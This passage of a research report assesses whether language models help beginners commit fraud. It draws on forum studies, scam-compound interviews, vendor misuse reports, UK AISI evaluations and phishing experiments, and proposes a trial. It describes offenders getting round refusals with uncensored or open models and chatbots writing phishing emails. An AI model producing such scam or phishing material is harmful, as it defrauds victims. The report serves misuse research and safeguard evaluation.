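| Romance scams and sexual chat under a false identity | Generated pictures, voices and replies, often alongside ready-made packs | Content and false identities; victim handling |
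| Faked voices and video in fraud against companies | Mostly discussion of news reports | Victim handling |
| Running servers and similar administration | Almost no discussion of AI agents | Technical setup |
| Moving and collecting the money | Almost no discussion of AI agents | Cash-out |

The people who did well with models in these trades usually had experience. Bot operators, for instance, already knew how to space out their activity so platforms wouldn't notice it. One seller who used a faked face to sell sexual content described answering customers in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, using the face on live video calls. That seller had started with simpler fakes and paid for better equipment and software over time.

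The last row, cashing out, matters most for the argument about bottlenecks. Hughes and colleagues list it among the "boring" tasks that a cybercrime business must automate to grow. They found no market for AI services that do this, and none of the guides and tutorials they would have expected.

Successful offenders have good reason to keep quiet, so an absence of posts may not mean an absence of use. Hughes and colleagues reply that forums are also markets, where a person with a reliable new method could sell it or gain status from it. Members do talk at length about models in the areas where models work. This is a strong reply, but one of their own findings complicates it. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then fell steadily, and they suggest that people talked less because the method had matured, so a lack of current discussion can also mean that a method works. If that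 had happened with cash-out, though, there should have been an early burst of talk about using AI for it, and they report none.

Hughes and colleagues found no advertisements for tools that used language models in a meaningful way, but their sample seems to have missed some services. Anthropic described a romance-scam bot that was already in use in 2025 on a messaging app, where a study centred on forums could easily overlook it.

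The sample also leaves out invitation-only forums and large organised groups. This matters less for beginners, who by definition don't belong to such groups, but it means that the finding of little disruption can't extend to fraud as a whole.

A second forum study, focused on fraud, found the same gap near the end of the process. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on one large darknet forum, a site reachable only through anonymity software. The posts run from February 2018 to January 2026. AI was spreading quickly in the communities that discuss hacking, stolen card data and fraud techniques. But only 8 of the more than 1,000 AI-related events were in the two communities about attacking banks and laundering money.

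Those two communities produced about 5 per cent of all posts and comments. If their members had been as interested in AI as everyone else, they would have accounted for roughly 50 of the events, so the communities' small size alone does not explain the shortage.

Sundriyal and colleagues describe adoption as rapid, which sounds less sceptical than the Cambridge-led study. The two findings are compatible, because people can discuss a tool constantly without earning anything from it. Sundriyal and colleagues also found that 71.6 per cent of users posted about only one of the study's six stages. That fits a trade in which people specialise and rely on others for the other stages, although many of these users may have visited only briefly.

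### Vibercrime and the stand-alone complex

Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures, at the extremes of what they consider plausible. In the milder one, "vibercrime", offenders adopt models piecemeal. Skilled programmers become somewhat more productive, and getting started becomes easy enough that more novices join, selling shoddy products they don't understand. The main ways of making money stay the same.

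The other future is the "stand-alone complex", a name taken from the science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*. In it, someone packages AI agents into a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that does work now divided among several specialist services. One person could buy it and earn an income from it with little need for partners.

A lone beginner would gain far more from the second future, by buying a kit. This makes uplift harder to measure, because a comparison with ready-made kits would hide the model's contribution if those kits contain a model. The fair comparison is with the kits beginners could get before kits included models.

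Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues saw only modest signs of either future, and they suspected that even the term "vibercriminal" was an overstatement. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals, study finds* describes the change as "an evolution rather than a revolution". Its title overstates the evidence, because spammers and bot operators have clearly taken up AI.

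Hughes and colleagues also think AI could lead people into crime less directly, through layoffs that push skilled developers into fraud. Forum members were increasingly afraid of losing legitimate programming work to AI. Developers who turned to fraud for this reason would be new to crime but not beginners in the sense used here, so their arrival would be little evidence of whether models can replace skill.

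### The attacks of autumn 2026

Hughes and colleagues warned that 2026 might bring a change that their data could not show, and in hacking it seems to have done so. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a notice of 24 November 2026, three officials of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks on organisations. The attackers were using frameworks, programs that guide a model through a long series of hacking steps, which security testers had designed to probe their own side's defences. They combined these with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

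The notice gives some support to the argument from kits. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the officials found no new weaknesses and no new capability in the agents' tools. The officials wrote that the frameworks were fast, persistent and inexpensive, and that they searched exhaustively. In other words, the attackers were using ready-made kits that now included a model.

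The notice is harder to reconcile with what Hughes and colleagues wrote about guardrails and spotting mistakes. Cheap open models were good enough for these attacks, so refusals by the leading commercial models gave less protection. The attackers may not have needed to give much guidance either. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina that the security company CrowdStrike studied. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how to search. The agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

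But an expert can also give short instructions to save time. CrowdStrike's analyst said dozens of groups the company tracks are handing more decisions to AI, but these may be experienced offenders. The officials reported a rise in attacks, which could come from the same number of attackers working faster. Neither the officials nor the analyst said how many of the people involved were new to crime.

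The evidence is also changing quickly. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered weaknesses. Three weeks later, officials described a rise in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September. Forum posts from 2024 about what models can't do are therefore a poor guide to what they can do in late 2026, at least for hacking.

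The same may not be true of fraud. The notice concerns breaking into computers, which doesn't require anyone to believe a lie. Stolen data may later help fraudsters choose their victims, but the officials did not trace what happened to the data or whether the attackers made any money. An agent can also try many ways into a computer system, learn from each failure and lose almost nothing. In fraud, a clumsy attempt may put off a victim for good or lead a bank to close the beginner's account, which may be the only one they have.

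## The view that the main gain is cheaper labour for established groups

A third view is that established groups gain the most from language models. They already know how to run a fraud from start to finish, and a model lets them do it with fewer people, or with people who are easier to recruit. They can also survive mistakes that would end a beginner's fraud. If a platform closes one account or a victim stops replying, the group has other accounts, other victims and experienced staff.

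The most detailed evidence comes from interviews that Gressel and colleagues conducted with 145 insiders and 5 victims between 2022 and 2025 for a study of romance-baiting. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so people who took the work willingly and stayed are probably under-represented.

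### Who does what in a compound

Gressel and colleagues worked out who did which job in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. Trafficked workers sketched floor plans from memory, and personnel staff confirmed the numbers. About 260 people, or 87 per cent of the staff, made first contact with victims and built their trust. The remaining 40 or so took the money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed everyone else.

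The study's abstract stretches this into a claim about scam labour in general, describing 87 per cent of it as "readily susceptible to automation". But the figure comes from a single division and counts the people who had these jobs. It doesn't measure how much of each job a model could do.

All 145 insiders described the handover of willing investors to senior staff. The groups gave the final phase only to their best people because it is short and a mistake can waste weeks of conversation. The handover may come later in some compounds. Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who spent four months in a compound on the Myanmar–Thai border, described his work in Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025). His bosses expected him to persuade at least two people a day to deposit money, which suggests that junior workers there took victims as far as a first payment.

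This division of labour affects what a group gains from a model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the 260 junior workers brings one victim a month to the point of investing, and the senior staff can deal with 300. The group completes 260 thefts. If a model makes each junior worker three times as productive, 100 of them can supply all 300 victims. Thefts rise by 15 per cent, while the number of junior workers needed falls by more than 60 per cent. The group could also train some of the other 160 for the senior work and steal much more, an option that a person working alone doesn't have.

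### What the workers used models for

In late 2024, Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in their interviews. All 34 insiders they interviewed after that said they used ChatGPT every day, mostly to polish the tone of drafts, translate, and draft replies based on the conversation so far. Workers copied and pasted text between two windows to do this.

Fuller automation was still at the pilot stage, meaning that fewer than 35 per cent of the 34 mentioned it. Some groups used models to write many variants of an opening message, or to help one worker keep several conversations going at once. Managers also collected and shared instructions that had worked well. Nobody reported a group that had automated the whole trust-building phase or the whole scam.

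OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, similarly reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that the offenders it had banned were repeatedly "building AI into their existing workflows" rather than designing new ones around it. One example was a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer errors.

A later case shows that a scam business can use a model for many parts of its work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes a network of accounts probably based in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border. The network ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and some members posed as police officers collecting fines. The network used ChatGPT to invent personas, write and translate messages, and make pictures of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens.

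Others in the network used it to draft announcements, translate messages between staff, and keep records of workers' debts, fines and loan repayments. Detention and attempts to escape came up in some conversations. A beginner working alone has no staff to manage, so only groups get this part of the benefit.

OpenAI estimates from the scammers' own messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Some reportedly lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses. It lists no use of ChatGPT for moving the money, which is weak evidence that the network moved it without AI, since OpenAI sees only what people do with its own products.

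### Why the groups still use people

The Poipet network also used ChatGPT to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs that came with flights, meals and a work permit. It was still recruiting people for this work even though it had a model that could chat.

Insiders explained to Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than automating conversations. To automate them, a group has to connect its own software to a model and pay for what it uses. The workers it already has can often copy and paste from a free account instead, as many of Okindo's fellow workers did.

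The insiders gave no figures, and the comparison may have changed since. Gressel and colleagues expected falling prices and police raids to favour automation, because software is much harder to raid than a building. The dating-app studio that Anthropic described had automated most of its conversations by April 2026, but it had to pay its staff and charged its users for messages, so automation made more financial sense for it than for a compound.

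So far, models seem to have made workers in scam compounds more productive without making them unnecessary. The Associated Press's *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore and had four days to make each victim fall in love. His native language is Malayalam, but software built on American AI models let him write to people in Turkey, Iraq, Argentina and elsewhere. He said he often chatted with more than 100 people in a shift, while supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks.

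Records that he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in a month, or nearly 1,700 a day, so most of them can have received little more than an opening message. Still, four days is much shorter than the weeks or months of courtship that Gressel and colleagues describe. If conversation costs a group almost nothing, the group may make more money by rushing through many victims and keeping the few who respond quickly. One worker's account can't establish that groups in general have made this change.

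According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026), the software also monitored his performance, and he said his captors beat him for poor results. He eventually paid about $5,300 to get out.

The Associated Press found at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar, built since a crackdown along the Thai border in autumn 2025. Groups should need fewer buildings if models were already replacing workers, so the construction suggests that the people running these frauds still expect to fill rooms with workers. Some of the compounds may only replace ones that the crackdown closed, so their number is weak evidence of the total workforce's size.

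The groups' reason for keeping people doesn't apply to a beginner, who has no captive workforce. A model saves someone working alone their own time, so it can be well worth paying for even if the people running a compound would find it too expensive.

### What a newcomer gets from the group

Many compound workers are newcomers to fraud, and their experience shows which parts of the job a model can take over. Okindo had been looking for work in Kenya when an agency offered him a customer service job in Bangkok. In the compound, he wrote to American estate agents, posing as a Texan cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean farmer who had made a fortune in cryptocurrency. He got local expressions from ChatGPT. When one of the agents asked about cryptocurrency or house prices in an American town, he pasted the question into the chatbot and sent back a credible answer.

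Reuters could not verify his whole account, though an anti-trafficking charity confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from compounds. If the account is accurate, the model helped him with things a fixed script handles badly. He also said he used the model to improvise new approaches, and that some of them worked on people who had already lost money to fraud.

His bosses gave him nearly everything else. They wrote a plan for each day of the week-long scam, including when to talk about property and when to bring up cryptocurrency. They also had the fake trading platform that received the deposits. Scroll.in, an Indian news site, reports that a group of men from Kerala similarly received scripts on their first working day in Poipet.

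The table puts these accounts together with those of Gressel and colleagues and OpenAI.

| Stage | What the group supplied | What people in the groups used models for |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The choice of scheme and victims; a timetable | New approaches, in one worker's account |
| Content and false identities | Personas, pictures, bought identities, prepared dialogue | Translation, tone, forged documents |
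| Technical setup | Computers and a fake investment platform | Pictures of trading screens |
| Victim handling | Training; senior staff for the final phase | Replies and answers to unexpected questions |
| Cash-out | Laundering | Nothing reported |

A lone beginner with the same model would have what the right-hand column lists but would need to find what is in the middle column elsewhere. Some of it is cheap. A team leader told one trafficked worker that a copy of a fake investment site cost a little over $200. A beginner could also do without much of what a compound provides, such as guards, dormitories and a personnel department, which exist only to manage a large workforce.

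The senior staff and the laundering are harder to do without, but even an established group may simply know whom to pay for them. OCCRP's *Huge Ecosystem of Unregulated Payment Providers Helps Scammers Collect Victims’ Money*, based on leaked documents, describes scam call centres that relied on outside firms to receive victims' money, using the firms' shell companies and account holders. A call centre with a steady flow of victims is a valuable customer for these firms, but a stranger with one theft a month probably isn't.

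Amerhauser and Goodwin (2026), in *A World of Deceit*, survey scam centres around the world and name six things that multiply their power: links with other groups, technology and bought-in criminal services, money, political protection, people, and geopolitics. A language model is a form of technology that can also replace some of the people. But the survey also covers scam centres in flats, villas and prison cells. A few friends in a flat don't need political protection, and they resemble a beginner much more than a guarded compound does. Interviews with compound workers give little evidence of how much a model would help such a small group.

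### Could individuals buy what groups have automated?

The main objection to this view is that it may describe only the first few years. Once somebody has built software that runs a hundred conversations, selling another copy costs almost nothing, so a person working alone could buy the capacity that used to require a hall full of workers. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, told the Associated Press that "maybe you don't need human scammers anymore". If it also handled cash-out, such a product would come close to the "stand-alone complex" that Hughes and colleagues imagined.

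There is a market in AI software for scammers. In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) examined two sets of programs that workers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. He did the research for C4ADS, an American non-profit research group that worked with the Associated Press. The sellers advertised openly on a messaging app as helpers for Chinese businesses expanding abroad. One product translated between more than 100 languages and had a chatbot that could learn the details of a profession, so that a user with little education could pose as an expert. Di Girolamo worked mainly from the programs' code and advertising, and did not measure how well the programs worked on victims.

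Many of the software's features are useful only to an employer. It captured workers' screens, recorded their hours and passed victims from one worker to another. It could also translate conversations into Chinese for supervisors. Di Girolamo argues that translation lets scam operators recruit people regardless of the languages they speak, which makes workers easier to find and replace. Although translation makes workers more capable, the group keeps the proceeds.

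The buyers whose income has been traced were large operations. TRM Labs calculated that scammers who had bought the software took in tens of millions of dollars, and the AI Incident Database lists $75 million for networks linked to one of the two products. These sums include everything the buyers stole, by any method, so they don't measure how much the software added. They may also overrepresent successful customers, because a beginner who bought a month's access and earned nothing would barely appear in payment records.

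Software companies also made these sales to groups, which is the opposite of the direction the objection assumes. A group with an unusually good system has reason to keep it to itself, since every copy it sells creates a competitor for the same victims. A software company doesn't compete for victims and earns more with every customer, so it is more likely to sell a product to individuals. The AI specialists some groups employ could also leave and start selling.

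The romance-scam bot that Anthropic found is the best sign that individuals are already buying such tools, although nobody knows how many of its users worked alone. The programs that Di Girolamo studied had more features, including ways to pay for things online. But he describes nothing in them that would launder a victim's savings, so a beginner who bought them would still have to find someone to take the money.

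## Planning and know-how: do models tell beginners more than a web search does?

Okindo's bosses gave him a plan for each day of the scam. A beginner working alone has to choose the fraud, the kind of victim and the order of steps. Much of this knowledge is already public because police forces, banks and journalists explain how frauds work to warn people. So a model has to do more than recite facts to improve on a web search at this stage. For instance, it might fit a plan to the beginner's circumstances.

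The most direct test of this is the AI Security Institute's evaluation, which Mai and colleagues published in February 2026.

### The Institute's test

The test covers romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation, in which the offender poses as the head of a company and tells an employee to make a payment. Mai and colleagues wrote a version of each fraud for each of their three offender profiles, which range from a non-technical individual to an organised group. Each version had twelve fixed prompts that followed the Institute's six stages in order. Police and policy experts checked that the prompts resembled what offenders would ask.

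The researchers tried the prompts on fourteen models, including two uncensored models, which had been altered to stop refusing harmful requests. With variations in wording and settings, they ran 20,088 evaluations. A language model scored the responses, and the researchers compared its scores with those of human raters.

The AI Security Institute describes two six-point scales for scoring model responses. "Actionability" measures whether an offender could use the response directly in a fraud. "Information access" measures whether the model gathered and combined information better than a basic web search would. A refusal scores 1 on both.

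| Score | What it means | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A refusal (1), or general information about as good as a basic search (2) | 88.5% of responses | 67.5% of responses |
| 3 | Between the two | about 6% | roughly 25% |
| 4 or more | Material that looks ready to use, or signs of specialised insight | 5.6% | roughly 7% |

The AI Security Institute concludes that these models gave "limited practical assistance for fraud", which fairly summarizes the actionability scores. But nearly a third of the responses scored above the level of a basic search for information, which is more than a reader would expect from that conclusion.

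Two limitations make that third less reliable. The automatic scorer agreed with human raters less on information than on actionability. The comparison with web search rests on expert judgement, and Mai and colleagues acknowledge that real searches would have strengthened their conclusions.

Models gave slightly more help with CEO impersonation than with romance scams, and the least with identity theft. In the researchers' statistical analysis, the offender's profile made less than a fifth as much difference as the type of fraud.

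The result shows only that the models didn't adjust their help much to the kind of person who seemed to be asking. It doesn't show that beginners gain as much as organised groups, because the scores measure the responses and not what anybody did with them. An organised group may already know everything in a response that would be new to a beginner, and the beginner may be unable to act on it.

### Refusals and uncensored models

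The choice of model made a large difference. Of the uncensored models' responses, 22.5 per cent scored 4 or more for actionability, about four times the overall rate. Requests that sounded innocent got more help than openly criminal ones, but their average actionability still ranged only from 1.45 for the most restrictive model to 3.26 for the most helpful, an uncensored model.

The pattern was slightly different for information, where the model with the highest average, 3.11, was an ordinary, unaltered one. This makes sense because explaining how a fraud works helps worried customers as well as offenders, so a model has less reason to refuse. Guardrails probably protect less against general know-how than against finished material.

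The uncensored models still showed traces of their safety training. When Mai and colleagues asked one for believable backstories for dating profiles, it supplied them but added "Don't try to create a fake persona or backstory". The response scored 4 for actionability anyway.

Other tests also suggest that refusals vary a lot between companies. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) left OpenAI's GPT models out of its simulated scams because they refused at the first turn, while eight other models took part. For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, journalists simply asked a mainstream chatbot for a phishing email aimed at older people, and it wrote one.

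EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) described a test in which 19 models attempted simulated romance scams. All 21 runs that asked for a bank transfer used open models, which anyone can download. That fits the idea that guardrails matter, although closed models could have failed to reach that stage for other reasons.

Forum members' complaints about refusals, collected by Hughes and colleagues, suggest the same thing. But a beginner can try another chatbot when one refuses, so the protection from refusals depends heavily on the least restrictive model that is good enough for the job.

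### Unwilling or unable?

A model can score low in the Institute's test because it refused or because it tried and did badly. The test therefore measures the help models give, which may be much less than they could give.

One of the AI Security Institute's main conclusions is that "safety alignment, not capability level, determines misuse risk", partly because it found no tendency for larger or newer models to score higher. However, a model that refuses gets a 1 however capable it is, so if refusals keep scores low, the scores won't reflect greater ability.

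The results from the uncensored models are inconclusive because both models were small, with 8 billion and 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Mai and colleagues did not test a leading model with its guardrails removed, which would have shown the most about what models are able to do. The small uncensored models gave more help than much stronger guarded ones, so a strong uncensored model might give far more.

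Among models that can reason at length before answering, responses that came after more reasoning were more helpful. But a refusal may need little reasoning, so this could be another effect of guardrails. One model's web-search version scored slightly lower than its ordinary version, and Mai and colleagues could not tell whether extra safeguards were the cause.

The Institute's results could go out of date, because it tested models from 2025 or earlier and newer ones have overtaken them. Newer models may score about the same if they still refuse, however capable they are. But the help available to beginners could increase suddenly if a strong open model without refusals becomes easy to get.

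### What the averages leave out

The Institute's test had six stages, but Mai and colleagues did not publish separate results for each one. The averages would look the same whether the models helped only with planning or with everything except planning.

The fixed prompts could also make the test overstate the help that beginners get. Experts helped write them, so even the non-technical "individual" asked sensible questions in a sensible order. A real beginner may not know what to ask, and might not think about where the money will go until a victim is ready to pay. But the test could understate the help too, since a real person can react to an answer, explain what is still unclear and come back the next day with a new problem.

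The test also covered only text. The Institute, also known as UK AISI, is extending its work on criminal misuse beyond text.

*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested whether models can devise a convincing fraud. Three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, invented scam scenarios from a topic and a difficulty level. These were compared with scenarios that people had designed with advice from anti-fraud specialists. The human designs succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 31.3 per cent for the best model's. The models' scenarios included requests for unrealistic sums that came too abruptly, and references to information about the target that didn't exist.

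These are mistakes of judgement that a beginner might not notice. However, the targets in this test were AI agents, and people may fall for different things. The comparison is also between a model working alone and people with expert advice. A beginner's own plan might do worse than 31.3 per cent, in which case even a mediocre plan from a model would be an improvement.

### What happens when people use the models

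No published trial appears to have compared novices planning or carrying out fraud tasks with and without a language model. Gressel and colleagues' experiment on romance scams compared a model with people who had six hours of training, so it didn't test what beginners gain from using one.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK. Those who talked with a chatbot learned as much about political issues as those who searched the web themselves, but no more. This supports the sceptics' view that models add little to facts already easy to find. But planning a fraud means choosing between options and putting steps in order, and someone can know many facts about a crime and still be unable to do this.

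The most similar trial involving crime concerns hacking. The Institute commissioned it from RAND, an American research organisation, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of tasks. Half of the participants could use leading models of the time.

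On the easiest attack, novices with a model were 18 percentage points more likely to finish than novices without one. For participants with technical skills, the gap was 5 points. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without a model. Most of the differences in completion could have been due to chance, so Aguirre and colleagues say there is limited evidence that novices gained more than skilled participants.

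In the study, the model helped novices most on the first questions of each attack, perhaps because it taught them some basics or gave them the confidence to carry on. If fraud works similarly, models may help people start a fraud more than they help them complete it. More people would then attempt fraud, but many would still fail at later stages.

Refusals also slowed people down. Half of those who had a model met at least one refusal, and 40 per cent of that group had to follow up three times or more. The delay would matter more to someone who was already thinking of giving up.

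The trial was out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to AI agents available in April 2026. The agents solved each one in under an hour, from simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge. Solving the whole set cost less than $20. A person had little to do except step in when a process got stuck.

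Fraud may not follow the same path, because an agent can't find out whether a plan for a romance scam works without trying it on a victim. Sperisen and colleagues also note that nobody was defending the systems in their challenges. Still, their result is a good reason not to treat the Institute's scores for models from 2025 as a forecast.

### A trial that would settle it

An experiment with volunteers could answer most of these questions without harming anyone. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers about the difficulties of such trials and collected their suggestions in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Several of the suggestions apply directly to fraud.

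The participants should be adults who meet the definition of a beginner, and finding enough of them takes work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in which researchers invited more than 7,000 people, vetted over 2,000 who registered, and ended up with 527 usable teams. They also tried to spread people with different amounts of chatbot experience evenly across the groups. That would be important here too, because one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected someone who had never used a chatbot to gain little at first but perhaps much more after six months.

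Volunteers would then go at random into one of four groups:

- Search: a web search and ordinary software.
- Search, kits and advice: the same, plus imitation ready-made kits and a person who answers questions, as an experienced forum member might.
- Guarded model: everything the group with kits and advice has, plus a leading model with its normal guardrails.
- Unguarded model: the same again, but with a version of that model that doesn't refuse, on computers the researchers control.

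Uplift, as defined here, is the difference in results between people who have kits and advice and people who also have a model. Comparing the guarded and unguarded models would show how much refusals prevent, and would cover the case missing from the Institute's test. Researchers should also test each model on its own, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

It is hard to keep AI away from participants who are supposed to work without it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, warns that search engines increasingly have AI built in and that participants can use a chatbot after hours. Locked-down laptops would help, as would letting participants admit at the end, without penalty, that they cheated. Some of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended such an amnesty.

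Every stage needs its own task and outcome. All the companies, people and money would be invented.

| Stage | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plan a fraud against an invented target | Fraud investigators' marks for the plan, including how many errors would end the fraud |
| Content and false identities | Write messages and invent a sender | Share of recipients who would respond, in an inbox that also contains harmless messages |
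| Technical setup | Build a website on a closed network | Whether it works, and how many hours it took |
| Victim handling | Talk to volunteers who hold play money | Share of volunteers who hand it over |
| Cash-out | Move play money out of a simulated bank while fraud staff look for it | Share of the money that the staff fail to stop |

The investigators should not know which group produced a plan. Every participant should start each stage from the same prepared position, because otherwise someone who couldn't build a website would never get to talk to a victim. Some volunteers could then attempt a whole fraud, to test whether gains at separate stages lead to more completed thefts.

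In *Creative Persuasion*, a partial precedent from before chatbots, Rajivan and Gonzalez (2018) had 105 people write phishing emails for a small bonus. Another 340 people then sorted these emails, mixed with harmless ones, while helping a fictional office manager with her inbox. No email went to a real victim. The example email that writers received affected how persuasive their own emails were, which is a good reason to give kits to everyone who gets a model. Otherwise, researchers might credit the model with results that a decent template would have produced.

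In that experiment, the bonus for persuading someone depended on a chance draw, because the recipients hadn't seen the emails yet. A new trial should instead pay writers only when they actually deceive a recipient, so that they have a reason to improve and can learn from failure.

Recipients would have to agree beforehand to take part in a study that might deceive them, and learn the truth afterwards. Conversations should be short, because weeks of false affection could hurt someone even if no money is at stake. The study could also train volunteers to commit fraud. An ethics committee should approve the tasks, and a separate group should decide which details are safe to publish. The biology trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) had both kinds of oversight, and its researchers registered their plans publicly before participants began.

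The trial would need about 200 people in each of its four groups, or 800 altogether, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 10 to 20 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If only 3 per cent of beginners complete a whole fraud and a model doubles that to 6 per cent, each group would need about 750. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers were far smaller, with a median of 110 participants, so it would be sensible to measure the separate stages first.

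If the broad view is right, beginners with a model should do clearly better at several stages than beginners with kits and advice, and more of them should complete the fraud. If skill was never the obstacle, the two groups should do about equally well. A large gain in planning alone would matter less, because beginners would still have to carry out the plan.

Volunteers differ from offenders in ways that no study design can fully remove. They don't risk prison, and they may give up sooner than someone who badly needs money. Simulated cash-out is the weakest part of such a study, because play money can't reproduce the problem of trusting a criminal stranger with the proceeds. Success in a simulated bank would show that a beginner understood the task, but not that anyone would agree to work with them.

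The researchers should also use the same version of the model throughout the trial, since companies often update their products without notice. That version will probably be old by the time the researchers publish. Repeating the model-only runs with each new release, as Sperisen and colleagues did for hacking, would be a cheap way to check whether the findings still hold and to decide when to bring in new volunteers.

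## Messages, translation and false identities: is this where beginners gain most?

Beginners could already get a lot of content without a language model. Ready-made kits include opening messages, and anybody can copy an old scam email, take a stranger's photographs or use free translation software. Content still seems the stage where models are most likely to help a beginner, because they are best at writing, but how much they add to these existing sources varies a great deal from one task to another.

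### Writing a convincing message

When everyone receives the same email, a model seems to do about as well as a good template. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes test emails sent to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its phishing training. Some got a password-reset message adapted from an earlier exercise, and 4.1 per cent of them clicked the link. Others got a survey invitation written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 3.7 per cent clicked. The researchers had picked the best of the model's three attempts, and a beginner might choose less well.

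The most often cited experiment has no such comparison. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 emails written by several models to 108 older volunteers in California, who knew only that they were in a study about emails. Twelve people, or 11 per cent, clicked a link in at least one email. Because most people received more than one, the success rate per email was lower, at 4.5 per cent.

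For comparison, Reuters, whose journalists worked with the researchers, cites a 5.8 per cent success rate, reported by the security company Proofpoint, for simulated scam emails that Proofpoint's clients sent their own employees. Office workers and retired volunteers may behave differently, so the two numbers don't show which emails were better. Heiding and Lermen's test shows that generated text can fool people, but nobody knows how many of the same volunteers would have clicked on an email copied from a real scam.

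The nearest thing to a test of beginners is *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024), a study from Brigham Young University in Utah. In it, 99 students wrote deceptive text messages to 25 volunteers, using facts the volunteers had supplied. GPT-4 wrote messages from the same short instructions. Each volunteer then ranked twelve messages, six by students and six by GPT-4, and marked the point in the ranking above which they would click.

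The volunteers said they would click on 28 per cent of GPT-4's messages and 21.3 per cent of the students'. With so few volunteers, the true difference could plausibly range from 3 points in the students' favour to 16 points in GPT-4's.

The study design probably makes the students look better than real beginners. They had been taught about phishing and had practised it, and the researchers discarded about a third of their messages before the test because they were incomplete, didn't ask the reader to click, or were otherwise unusable. If every discarded message counted as a failure, the students' rate would fall to about 14 per cent, half of GPT-4's. That assumption is too harsh, since the students had only about 15 minutes to write up to four messages and a real offender could take longer. But the lower rate suggests that a model may help beginners mainly by preventing very bad messages,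 a benefit that an average of only the usable messages would miss.

A template also prevents very bad messages, but the students didn't have one, and none of them wrote with GPT-4's help. The experiment therefore compares a model with novices, and doesn't show how much novices gain from a model when they could copy something instead.

### Tailoring a message to its reader

Spear phishing messages are written individually around facts that a template can't include, such as the reader's job or latest project. Writing them used to take a lot of time. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports that researching one person and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes. The team's automated tool did the same work for about four cents.

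The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. A random quarter got an ordinary spam email, toned down until email programs accepted it, and 12 per cent of them clicked. The click rate was 54 per cent for an email written by human experts, 54 per cent for the tool's emails, and 56 per cent for emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same rates, but the models date from 2024.

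Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind the observed 54 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 35 to 70 per cent. The tie with the experts is also less impressive than it sounds, because the experts sent their whole group a single email offering research work, while the tool wrote a different email for each person. A beginner could have copied the experts' email and used it on the same students without any model, although it would not have suited a more varied group.

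A beginner wouldn't have the tool either. Experts built it and wrote its instructions, which ran to more than 2,000 characters and drew on research into persuasion. The experiment therefore shows what skilled people can automate.

Czybik and colleagues' larger study also included tailored emails, and the expert did much better with these. A senior phishing researcher spent five minutes reading about each of 100 employees and two minutes writing each email. Of these emails, 24.2 per cent got a click, compared with 10 per cent from an automated system using small open models. Bigger models might have narrowed the gap, since the researchers got better profiles from ChatGPT in a small trial.

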